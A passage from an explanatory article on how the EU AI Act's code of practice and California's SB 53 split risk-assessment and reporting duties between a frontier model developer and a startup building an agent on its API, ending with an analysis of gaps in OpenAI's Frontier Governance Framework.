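| The startup, in June | Has duties for the system but not for the model; the developer must consider the startup's use if it learns of it | Has no duties under the law; the developer probably owes no new report |

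In the EU, whether the developer needs a new assessment in May depends on what it tested in March. If it tested the model with a good scaffold, a browser and a terminal, and found the risks acceptable, it can keep its report and monitor the new product. If it tested the model without tools, adding the terminal could change the cyber results enough to require a new assessment before release.

The startup's agent can also affect the developer's duties. If many customers begin using the model through such agents, its use may have changed materially, which is one of the code's grounds for an update. The developer has to notice the change first. It can monitor API requests, but it may not know what the startup's software does with the answers or which accounts the agent can reach. National authorities would normally supervise the startup's system, and the AI Office would supervise the developer's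 model.

Under California's SB 53, the developer should have published a transparency report by the time it first opened the API, because that made its model available for combination with other software. The startup is not a frontier developer because it did not train a frontier model. Fine-tuning the model would not make it one unless the startup itself used computing power on the scale of the law's threshold. The startup could therefore release its agent to the public without anyone publishing an assessment of it under the law.

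There are good reasons to place most duties on the model's developer, which controls the weights, can test a version that doesn't refuse requests, and has far more money and expertise than a typical startup. Making every company run biology tests whenever it adds a tool would waste effort and reveal little. But the startup knows which permissions its customers grant, and those permissions often determine how much harm an ordinary failure does. Neither law's rules for frontier models require the startup to test for such failures.

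### How OpenAI reads its duties

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to cover both laws in one document. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and said the new document applies relevant parts of that framework to specific legal requirements. An Irish subsidiary is responsible for compliance in the EU, and another OpenAI company is responsible in the United States.

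In the legal framework, OpenAI uses California's figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI also covers harmful manipulation because the EU code does. The code requires measurable risk tiers for that category, but OpenAI includes none in the framework and calls its approach exploratory. It thinks monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing the model. The published framework is a summary, so the version the AI Office receives may contain more detail.

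OpenAI's rule for updating reports is narrower than the code in some respects. Its examples of reasons to update a report are further training, riskier uses or integrations, and serious incidents. They do not include additional tools or more computing at run time, both of which are in the code. They refer to integrations into "OpenAI's systems", whereas the code refers to AI systems in general. These are only examples, and a startup's agent could still count as a riskier use of the model. But someone at OpenAI who followed only this rule might overlook a change listed in the code.

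OpenAI also limits this promise to models subject to the EU Act. For California, its document gives no test for when a model is "substantially modified", although the law requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they decide this. In the closest passage, OpenAI says it may run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. Those evaluations can lead to new safeguards or an updated report for the EU, but OpenAI does not link them to publication in California.

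Customers therefore cannot predict from the document whether OpenAI would publish a report when it gives an unchanged model new tools. OpenAI published one for dots, as an appendix to Astra's system card. On the narrower reading of SB 53, it could have launched dots without publishing that report.
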